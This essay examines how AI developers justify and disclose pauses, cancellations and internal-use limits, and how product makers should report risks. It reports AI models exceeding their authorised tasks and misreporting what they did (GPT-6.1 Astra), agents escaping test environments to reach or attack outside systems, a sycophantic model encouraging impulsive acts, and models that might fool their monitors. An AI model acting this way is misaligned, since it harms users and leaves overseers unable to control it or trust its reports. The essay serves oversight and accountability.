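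On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large training run, an agent breached the safeguards and reached an outside chatbot, which led to another pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes the stronger containment under which training resumed. When OpenAI had its own models attack the barriers, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. In August, by contrast, the company had said that new requirements were in place but had published little evidence that they would hold.

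### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this later that day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The combination is worse than either fault alone, because a user who gets an honest report can at least undo an action that went too far. These faults also mattered more in this model than in most, because people had expected a major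 improvement in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Outsiders can't check the decision against "the bar". The Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous abilities, and neither of these faults is one. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on its alignment tests, or the scores a model needs for internal use or release. Because companies publish system cards when they release models, the public may get the least evidence about the models that did worst.

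The company could fix this with a page or two giving the scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra on the two tests, the score needed for release, and its best explanation of why the newer model got worse. It should also say whether employees still use the cancelled model, because cancelling a release doesn't by itself end internal use.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its system card has a section on "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI evidently kept testing for dishonesty. To judge whether the new model had overcome the faults, a reader would want results for all three models on the same tests. OpenAI (2026) followed good practice here with GPT-6 Astra, noting in the system card's change log that it had revised some alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions. Such results help readers tell whether a later model's score changed because of the model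 or the test.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection is strong, since OpenAI could have released the model and readers might never have learned how close the decision was. But a public authority would also need to know how much deception is too much, and OpenAI has not given it a starting point for setting that limit.

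### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release but gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It called the programme Project Glasswing.

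Anthropic said in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, which is consistent with the policy because cyberattacks are not among the four threats it covers. The restriction was therefore Anthropic's choice, and the company was open about that. It also published a full system card for a model that most readers couldn't use, which is much more than the public got for GPT-6.1 Astra.

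The condition for wider release was vaguer. Anthropic said it hoped to make models of this kind generally available once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, but it did not say how well those safeguards had to work. It has since released the Claude Fable models, which have additional safeguards. Anthropic evidently came to consider its safeguards good enough, but readers have no earlier standard to compare them with.

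Limited access also raises a question of fairness. Attackers may target a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, and neither is likely to be on a list of large partners. OpenAI took a broader approach that month. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, it was expanding a programme of identity checks and access tiers to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in the top tier. This helps more defenders but also gives more people a chance to misuse the model. A company that restricts access should publish how it selects users and how others can apply, so that people outside the group can debate who should have access.

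### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, and news outlets disagreed about what the company was delaying. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also referred to a release in its headline, but described a delay in training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) called it a training delay.

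Amodei's essay settles the matter. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The confusion probably arose because Amodei also disclosed two other restrictions:

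- **Pretraining of the next model:** delayed from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
- **General release of new frontier models:** paused until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse, with no stated length.
- **Full internal deployment of one frontier model:** delayed while Anthropic continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, also with no stated length.

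The six weeks apply only to pretraining. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers could keep using Anthropic's existing models. The pause in releases would matter more to them, but Amodei gave less detail about it. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Amodei's passage doesn't make clear whether the pause came before or after those releases, or which launches it delayed.

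Amodei said Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted a "higher standard" of alignment and security than it had at the time, not in response to any incident. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The passage doesn't describe the higher standard or link the decision to any threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so if pretraining begins on 15 January, outsiders will know only that Anthropic was satisfied with its progress.

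A reader on LessWrong asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic may have recently finished pretraining other models and might need its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Some evidence suggests that the company made real sacrifices. It is moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. But Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research would continue and make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

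Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to other news too, but they evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. To show that the pause was real, Anthropic could publish the original start date, how it is using its computers in the meantime, and the security and alignment targets it must meet.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. They disagree mainly about how soon anyone will know how to make a superintelligent system safe. Amodei wrote that Anthropic believes it can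 build AI safely and would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". If this is a stopping criterion, it is broader than anything in the company's policy, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close it is to being met. Amodei could make it more useful by naming a few findings that would change the company's mind.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Withdrawing a system that people already use is harder than delaying its release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI found that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could harm someone in a mental health crisis.

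Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it still had that version, which it had tested and users knew. A company that deletes or neglects its old versions may not be able to restore one.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on. People tend to reward agreement, and the new signal had probably weakened the one that had limited flattery. The usual tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged flattery, but the company did not test for flattery before release and had not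 set a level of flattery at which it would withdraw a model.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was hard to measure and the trial results looked good. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later is consistent with that promise. The company had explained one discretionary decision clearly enough to draw a rule from it, although the rule still had no numerical threshold.

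### What a notice of withdrawal should contain

OpenAI's account was good at explaining the cause, but a customer who depends on a model also needs instructions. Suppose the company that supplies the pharmacy chain's model finds a dangerous fault. It might send this notice:

> At 14:00 UTC today we are switching off version 4.2 for all customers. It overstates the safe dose of some medicines in about 1 in 200 answers about dosage, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for version 4.1. The fault began with our update of 20 February. Your requests will go to version 4.1, which will stay available for at least six months, unless you choose to have them fail. We ask you to review dosage answers that your customers have received since 20 February and warn anyone who may have relied on a wrong one. We will help you search your records for free. Hospitals and emergency services can reach our engineers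 by phone at any hour. Version 4.2 will return only if it does at least as well as 4.1 on 20,000 new dosage questions. We will publish our findings within 30 days.

The date a fault began is easy to leave out, but the pharmacy needs it to find the affected customers. Switching the model off protects later users but doesn't help someone who has already written down the wrong dose. OpenAI doesn't appear to have individually warned people who had received bad advice from the flattering version of GPT-4o. That would have been difficult with hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI could have shown a message in ChatGPT to everyone who had used that version.

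The notice also lets each customer choose between an older model and no model. A shop that uses the model to write product descriptions will want to keep working, while the pharmacy may prefer its chatbot to stay offline until a pharmacist has tested version 4.1. An email sent on a Saturday may go unread, so the developer should also send an error message that the customer's software can recognise and act on.

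How much warning a developer should give customers depends on the danger. For a fault like this one, it should switch the model off and notify them at the same time. If it is retiring a model because a newer one is safer, it can give them weeks or months to test the replacement. The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off downloaded copies, so it has to rely on the notice to persuade people to stop using them.

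Individual users may depend on a model in ways a contract doesn't cover. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they were attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A company should explain such a change to these users in plain language, let them keep their conversations, and tell them where to find human support. It should do the same in an urgent safety withdrawal, even if the explanation has to come afterwards.

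### Which decisions followed a published criterion

| Decision | What the company found | Criterion published beforehand | Evidence released | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery, encouragement of impulsive actions | Guidelines against flattery, but no trigger for withdrawal | A detailed account of the cause | New tests and a broader review before release |
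| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Exceptional ability to find and exploit security flaws | None | A full system card | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, with no required level |
| OpenAI pauses training after the Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Models escaped a test and attacked outside systems | None | An account of the incident and the new controls | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
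| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August 2026 | A possible, later confirmed, Critical rating | A halt at the Critical level | Test results, then a system card | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception, more actions beyond the task | A general promise to block releases over such behaviour | Statements to the press | None published |
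| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Alignment and security below the standard it wanted | None cited | A description in an essay | Satisfactory progress by January |

Only the August slowdown followed a specific threshold that the company had published beforehand. Even then, OpenAI stopped less than the wording of its rule suggested, and it decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra followed a general promise, but the company decided at its own discretion how much deception was too much. The other four decisions were discretionary, and the companies explained them afterwards with varying amounts of evidence.

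Discretion worked fairly well in these cases. A company that acted only on its written thresholds could have released GPT-6.1 Astra and kept the flattering version of GPT-4o in service. But the public hears mostly about the times when a company held back. If another model got an equally bad result and the company released it anyway, outsiders would have trouble finding out, because they would have no published criterion for judging that the company should have stopped.

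Each discretionary decision also exposed a gap in a company's policy. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI could have added a rule that it would stop similar tests after any escape from a test environment until an outside reviewer had checked the fix. If a company wrote such a rule within a month or so, while the staff involved still remembered what they considered too dangerous, readers could hold the company to it the next time.

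## Reporting on models used inside the company

A company can use a model internally without releasing it to the public. 吕 (2026) reported in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* that by August 2026, Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Outsiders learned about Model 2 from a risk report, and might never have heard of it if Anthropic published safety information only when it released a model.

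### What disclosure at release misses

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and uses it to write code and training data until releasing a successor in June. The system card published in June covers only the successor. If the January model wrote a wrong drug dose into the successor's training conversations, a pharmacy chain's chatbot built on the successor could repeat the mistake, and the pharmacy chain would not know where it came from.

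Deliberate tampering by a misaligned model, one of the threats in Anthropic's August report, would be worse because the damage would already be in the new product when it was released. Outsiders could also steal a powerful internal model, and insiders could misuse it, perhaps through tools with fewer restrictions than the public version.

The proposal by Charnock and colleagues covers any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, whether or not the public can also use it. These tasks include AI research, generating training data, testing other models, and maintaining the systems on which the company builds models. This boundary is sensible because a developer could otherwise release a model to a few customers and stop reporting on its work inside the company, even though that work hadn't changed.

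### The four categories

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that developers should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, give their scores on a few tests of AI research skills, and report what share of its computing for running models goes to them. If an internal model is a variant of a public one, outsiders can infer what safety training it probably had. A growing share of computing could mean that the company is automating its research faster. But these facts could reveal business plans, and a competitor that saw a sharp rise in the computing share might speed up its own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying some of this information, publishing only broad summaries of computing use, or giving the figures privately to regulators and outside reviewers.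 Sharing the computing figures privately seems best, because even a broad summary would alarm competitors if it showed a jump from about a fifth to about a half.

Usage covers the tasks a model performs, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This information helps show how far a mistake could spread before anyone noticed. Developers may object that disclosure would expose valuable working methods or attract criticism for giving models too much freedom. Charnock and colleagues reply that a public summary can leave out the methods, which trusted outsiders can examine in private. They concede that regulators may still dislike what they find, but argue that the company also benefits from finding a dangerous practice early.

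On safety mitigations, they ask which safeguards apply to internal models, whether testers have tried to make the models fool their monitors, and how the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them. Outside scrutiny can improve these safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

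The security objection is strongest here, since a detailed description of a monitor could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid it. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish alignment methods, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch violations. A company can usually publish the methods safely, but should share sensitive details of the safeguards only with trusted outsiders. It could still publish how often a monitor failed without explaining how to defeat it.

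Governance covers which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and what staff do when a model behaves worryingly. For example, a company might forbid a model to change its own weights or to read customer data unsupervised. Knowing roughly how many employees have access helps outsiders judge the risk of insider misuse and whether a small group controls a very powerful system.

Companies may not want to reveal weak procedures, and a duty to publish could discourage them from looking for problems. They might also cite a competitor's weaker rules to justify their own. Charnock and colleagues reply that OpenAI already publishes some of this information, that reviewers can keep sensitive findings confidential, and that the law already requires some disclosures. Confidentiality might make a company more candid with its reviewers, but it doesn't help the public unless the reviewers can at least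 publish their conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that they consider especially useful and relatively easy to answer. An imaginary developer might answer them like this:

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models? | Our newest internal model finds twice as many security flaws as our public one and is about equal in biology |
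| What safeguards apply? | We record every session, an automated monitor checks all of them within an hour, and the model has no internet access |
| What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Engineers read 62 percent of last month's 4,000 changes line by line, and another AI model checked the rest |
| What worrying behaviour does the company look for, and how will it respond? | If a model tries to turn off its monitoring, the engineer on duty suspends its access within 15 minutes |

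The total number of changes matters as much as the percentage. In this example, 1,520 of the changes were not read by any person, and readers of the report would want to know whether any of those changes affected the safety tests.

A developer could report its internal use of models in a system card, but the card would leave out internal work unrelated to the released model. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. They would require the company to report new privileged uses even if it thought the overall risk was unchanged. Otherwise, a company could keep expanding a model's role and leave each step out of its reports because that step seemed safe.

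Outsiders can't easily verify such reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a false statement stays on record and could cause trouble later. But it can cause trouble only if someone discovers it was false, which is much harder when nobody outside the company can use the model.

### What companies report now

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a risk report to cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model's risks in these areas significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, without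 waiting for the next report.

The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches this conclusion, which could be long after staff start using the model. If staff start using it on 1 March and the company decides on 10 May that the risk is significantly greater, it would have until 9 June to publish, 100 days after first use. Anthropic could make the rule much easier to check by counting the 30 days from first use, or at least by publishing both dates.

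The rule for internal models also omits chemical and biological weapons. A model that was much better at designing them but no riskier in the other two areas wouldn't have to appear in a report until Anthropic released it. This omission is harder to defend because the lapse on Anthropic's contractor platforms shows that many more people than a few employees can have access to models without the usual filters.

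Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic seems to have used the full 30 days for the August edition, which it published on the 14th, since METR calls the models covered the "July 15th models". If the next report comes six months later, the description will be seven months old by then, apart from any updates. A useful rule requires Anthropic to revisit decisions to deploy such models internally between reports, explaining how it made them and whether they still look reasonable.

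The August report covers Anthropic's review before internal deployment and its monitoring of internal use, including evaluations of the automated monitoring. This is far more than outsiders usually get. However, the public version gave a less complete picture of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Anthropic told the public that AI had accelerated its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling of the pace is one of the warning signs in its policy. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. Publishing a range would have given readers much more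 information and probably revealed few secrets.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The company's position since then is unclear. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, wrote that Anthropic had said it met the threshold. Crossing it makes outside review compulsory for a risk report with significant redactions.

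OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also applies to internal agents that represent a substantial advance in capability. Charnock and colleagues cite several of OpenAI's disclosures about internal use. The company has described how it monitors its coding agents and which teams handle alarms, and has said its researchers used its coding model Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. Its account of pausing a model built for long tasks after limited internal use is more informative, because it shows that OpenAI restricted a model before the public could use it.

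Constantin reported in November that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Readers can learn from this that AI is helping to build its successors, but to judge the risk they would also need to know which tasks the models did and how much of the work people checked. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks from internal use. Assessments like this can make companies easier to compare, since each company otherwise chooses what to report.

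Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could base public reports on the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that California requires, with sensitive details removed.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

When Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in November, it also announced a limit on internal use. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving future models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable systems, which then do the same. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and said it might become longer.

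The wait is an unusual stopping criterion because it applies even if the model passes every test, so staff don't have to agree that something is wrong before holding the model back. But the restriction ends automatically. Neither Constantin nor BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) mentions a test the model must pass before it starts research on day 15. The pharmacy chain, by contrast, restores its dosage feature only after a corrected version passes. Anthropic could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum wait of 14 days and extending it until the model meets a published standard.

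The rule is also ambiguous. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and a wait that starts after training might not cover that period. It is also unclear which models "advance the frontier". During the wait, Anthropic could presumably still test the model for safety, but the rule seems to forbid using it to generate training data for its successor. Repairing software that both safety and capability researchers use is harder to classify. Anthropic could adapt Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks to show which ones are forbidden.

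The 14-day wait would probably slow research only slightly at first. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20 percent faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they would complete work that takes about 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait would set them back a little over two days. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends for the whole industry, would set them back 10 to 15 days.

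For now, the main benefit may be more time for testing. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before deploying it widely inside the company. Two weeks would give testers much longer to find problems before the model can influence its successor.

The wait would matter much more if models became able to build their successors within days. If every model in a chain had to wait 14 days before helping with the next, the chain could grow by at most 26 models in a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lower that maximum to between four and six. Amodei therefore has a reasonable argument that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, but 26 generations in a year could still be far too many for people to assess properly.

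BNN Bloomberg says the 14 days differ from Amodei's recommendation because AI companies are under pressure to balance safety with investors' demands. A common rule would ease that pressure, but the pressure isn't evidence that 14 days is long enough to make a model safe.

Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's new measures over time. The July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy predates the wait and doesn't include it. If Anthropic added the wait to the policy, any later change to it would need the board's approval and an entry in the policy's public record of changes, neither of which is required for a commitment made only in an essay.

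The public has almost no way to check whether Anthropic keeps to the waiting period, because outsiders don't know when training ends or when staff start using a model for research. An evaluator with access to the company's records could compare those dates and look for prohibited work between them. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to do this if their agreements cover it.

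Even then, the public might see little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to hide research methods, but it's a weak reason to hide whether a two-week wait took place. After each wait, Anthropic could publish something like this:

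> We finished training this model on 2 March and allowed staff to use it for AI research from 16 March. On 5 March, an engineer started two research jobs with it by mistake. We stopped them within an hour and deleted the results. Safety testers found one new way to evade our monitors, and we fixed this before 16 March. An outside evaluator checked the access records for the whole period and found no other violations.

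## What product makers should publish

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still know very little about the homework app, bank chatbot or recruitment tool that another company builds on it. People who use those products seldom read the model's system card and wouldn't find answers to most of their questions there, so the product maker has to provide them.

### Why the developer's tests aren't enough

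CDT and Data & Society, two American non-profits, gave two reasons for this in 2024 comments on draft government guidance. One is that a developer has to turn a broad worry such as manipulation into something it can measure, and the measure may not suit the product. For example, the developer might test how readily a model agrees with its users. The result matters little for an app that sets reminders but a great deal for a tutor, because a model that gives in when a student insists on a wrong answer reinforces the mistake.

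The other reason is that product makers change how the model works. The comments cite studies that found extra training could undo a model's safeguards even when the training data looked harmless. Some ways of writing instructions, such as including worked examples, also weakened safeguards. Those studies used models that are now obsolete, so their failure rates probably don't apply today. But a product maker can't tell whether its changes have a similar effect until it tests the finished product.

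A product can also add new risks even if every original safeguard still works. A tutor that remembers last week's conversation may become a lonely 14-year-old's closest friend. If the company connects the tutor to web search, a malicious page can give it instructions. If a school makes the tutor compulsory, students can no longer opt out.

### What the developer has to pass on

A company with twelve employees might sell a maths and science tutor for teenagers, built on a general model that runs on its developer's servers. The developer might tell the company the following, but the company would still have work to do.

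| Subject | What the developer reports | What the tutoring company still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Tested uses | Homework help for adults, in English and Spanish, in conversations of up to 20 messages | How the model behaves with teenagers, and over weeks of use |
| Known failures | It often accepts a wrong answer if the user insists | Whether students learn wrong methods from it |
| Active safeguards | Refusal training always applies, but the self-harm filter runs only in the developer's own app | How to detect a student in crisis |
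| Model changes | 90 days' notice, with the old version available until then | Whether the new version passes the company's tests |

The entry on active safeguards is the easiest to overlook. Someone who has tried the developer's own app may assume that its filters protect every product built on the model. In this case, that mistake would leave suicidal students without that protection.

The developer should also report problems it discovers later. Partnership on AI recommends that developers notify their partners of significant incidents, and says product makers still need to evaluate the risks of their particular use.

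Only the product maker can report who uses the product, which instructions, data and tools it added, and what went wrong in practice. The developer may see the text that passes through its servers, but it wouldn't know that a user is 14 or that she failed an exam because of a wrong formula.

### The tutoring company's risk assessment

The tutor has 40,000 users aged 13 to 17, who hold a million conversations a month. The company could publish this assessment:

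| Harm | Who is exposed | Before added safeguards | Added safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor misses a sign that a student is suicidal | Students in about 200 conversations a month | Missed in 40 of 500 staged conversations | A separate detector shows a helpline and alerts trained staff | Missed in 5 of 500, or about 2 real conversations a month |
| The tutor teaches something wrong | All students, especially those writing in a second language | Errors in 1.5% of solutions, and in 4% for second-language writers | A calculator checks every numerical step | Errors in 0.5% and 1.5% |
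| A student relies on the tutor for company | 240 students who used it for over two hours a day | No reliable test | A two-hour daily limit, and no memory of personal matters | Unknown until a survey in May |
| The tutor does a student's homework | Classmates whose honest work looks worse by comparison | It did so in 30 of 100 attempts | Hints before answers | It did so in 6 of 100 |

The figure of 200 conversations is an estimate based on the 198 cases staff confirmed last month and on staged tests, in which the tutor missed 5 of 500. The tests suggest a miss rate of about 1 percent, but with so few misses, the true rate could be as high as 2.1 percent, or about four conversations a month. It could be even higher if real teenagers express despair less directly than the adults who wrote the tests.

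The detector also wrongly flags about 1,000 conversations a month, mostly homework about poisons or radiation doses. Staff spend about 83 hours checking them, at five minutes each. The company should publish the number of false flags too, because staff are reading the private conversations of students who are well.

Parents may find the "unknown" about reliance more useful than a reassuring sentence, because it tells them what to watch for at home.

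### Complaints and stopping criteria

The same page should tell people how to report a problem and what would make the company turn something off:

> Anyone can report a problem with the tutor, including parents, teachers and friends who don't use it. A person will reply within one working day. We are not a crisis service, so if someone is in danger, call the emergency services first. Every three months we publish the number of complaints and what we changed. We test the tutor with 500 new staged conversations every month. If it misses more than 8 signs of crisis, our head of student safety turns off free conversation that day, and students can use only our prepared exercises. We do the same if a student comes to serious harm and the tutor may have contributed. We restore free conversation only after we have fixed the cause and the corrected version has passed the test.

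The limit of 8 misses keeps the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate just below 3 percent. At 3 percent, the tutor would miss six real conversations a month. Publishing these figures lets parents object if they think that is far too many.

The prepared exercises would leave students who are revising for an exam with a working product.

### When the developer updates the model

On 1 March, the developer announces that version 7 will replace version 6 in 90 days. It describes the new version as better at mathematics and at finishing long tasks. The tutoring company runs its tests on both versions and finds that errors in solutions have fallen from 0.5 to 0.3 percent.

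Version 7 fails the crisis test. Without the detector, it misses 120 of the 500 staged conversations, compared with 40 for version 6. It keeps so closely to the task that it answers a desperate message by returning to the algebra. The detector still catches seven in eight of the conversations the model misses, but that now leaves 15 misses instead of 5. This is over the limit, so the company stays on version 6.

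The product maker also reports the fault to the developer, because other products for teenagers probably have the same problem. It then rewrites its instructions and tests version 7 on 500 new conversations. This time the tutor misses 4.

Next, the company gives version 7 to 2,000 students for two weeks. This trial is a good way to find confusing explanations and technical faults. But only about five conversations would include a sign of crisis, far too few to distinguish a 1 percent miss rate from a 3 percent one. A company that relied on a gradual release without the staged tests would probably have noticed only the improvement in mathematics.

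Before releasing the new version to all students, the company publishes a short note with the date, the old and new results, and the change to its instructions. If the developer had replaced the model without notice, the tutor would have missed about six conversations a month, instead of two, until the next monthly test.

### What EU law requires

The EU already requires part of this exchange. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that plan to build on it enough documentation to understand its abilities and limitations. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change it. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use rules and integration instructions, but the Act doesn't explicitly require failure rates or a list of the filters that remain active. Free and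 open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, so a company that builds on an open-weight model may get the least information, even though it has to supply most of the safeguards itself.

The Act is stricter about "high-risk" uses, which include analysing CVs and evaluating school exams (Euronews, 2025). A tutor for practice at home probably isn't high-risk. But if the tutoring company turned someone else's general chatbot into a tool for marking exams, it would take over the provider's legal duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, would then require the chatbot's original maker to supply technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing.

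The original maker can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough. A separate rule requires companies that supply a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access they will give. That rule has no similar opt-out, but a developer can still decline to supply anything for high-risk systems.

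The Act also regulates organisations that use high-risk systems, such as a school that marks exams with one. If the school has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who could be affected, what harm could follow, how people will supervise the system and how to complain. The July amendments let them reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire.

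None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules for uses covered by Annex III of the Act, including education and employment, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a school can suspend a dangerous exam-marking system under its own policy, but Article 26 doesn't require it to.

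The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It advises organisations to assign responsibility for overriding, disengaging or deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and to keep monitoring any pre-trained model they build on. The framework sets no limits or deadlines, so an organisation could follow the first recommendation by naming a person who can turn the system off without deciding when that person should do so.

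### California's rules on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, in effect since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, a friendly tutor that remembers its students might qualify even though the company sells it to teach algebra. The law exempts bots "used only for" certain purposes, such as customer service or technical assistance.

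A company that offers such a chatbot must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and publish details of it. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many times it referred users to crisis services. That number is hard to interpret on its own. If the tutor's detector began catching 150 cases a month instead of 198, the company would report fewer referrals, and readers might conclude that fewer students were at risk. Reporting the total number of users and the detector's miss rate in staged tests would prevent this misreading.

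In September 2026, California added SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", for users under 18. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. The text, available from CalMatters (2026), requires a company to document a risk assessment before it offers a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot, which includes any update that materially changes how the chatbot performs. If the law covers the tutor, the switch to version 7 would probably require a new assessment, even though the tutoring company didn't make the new model.

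The assessment must summarise the company's test results for physical, financial and severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and discrimination. A company that used only public tests must explain why it ran no others. But the law doesn't require the company to publish the assessment. Parents will get a "child safety policy" that describes the protections in general terms, but they may not learn how often those protections fail.

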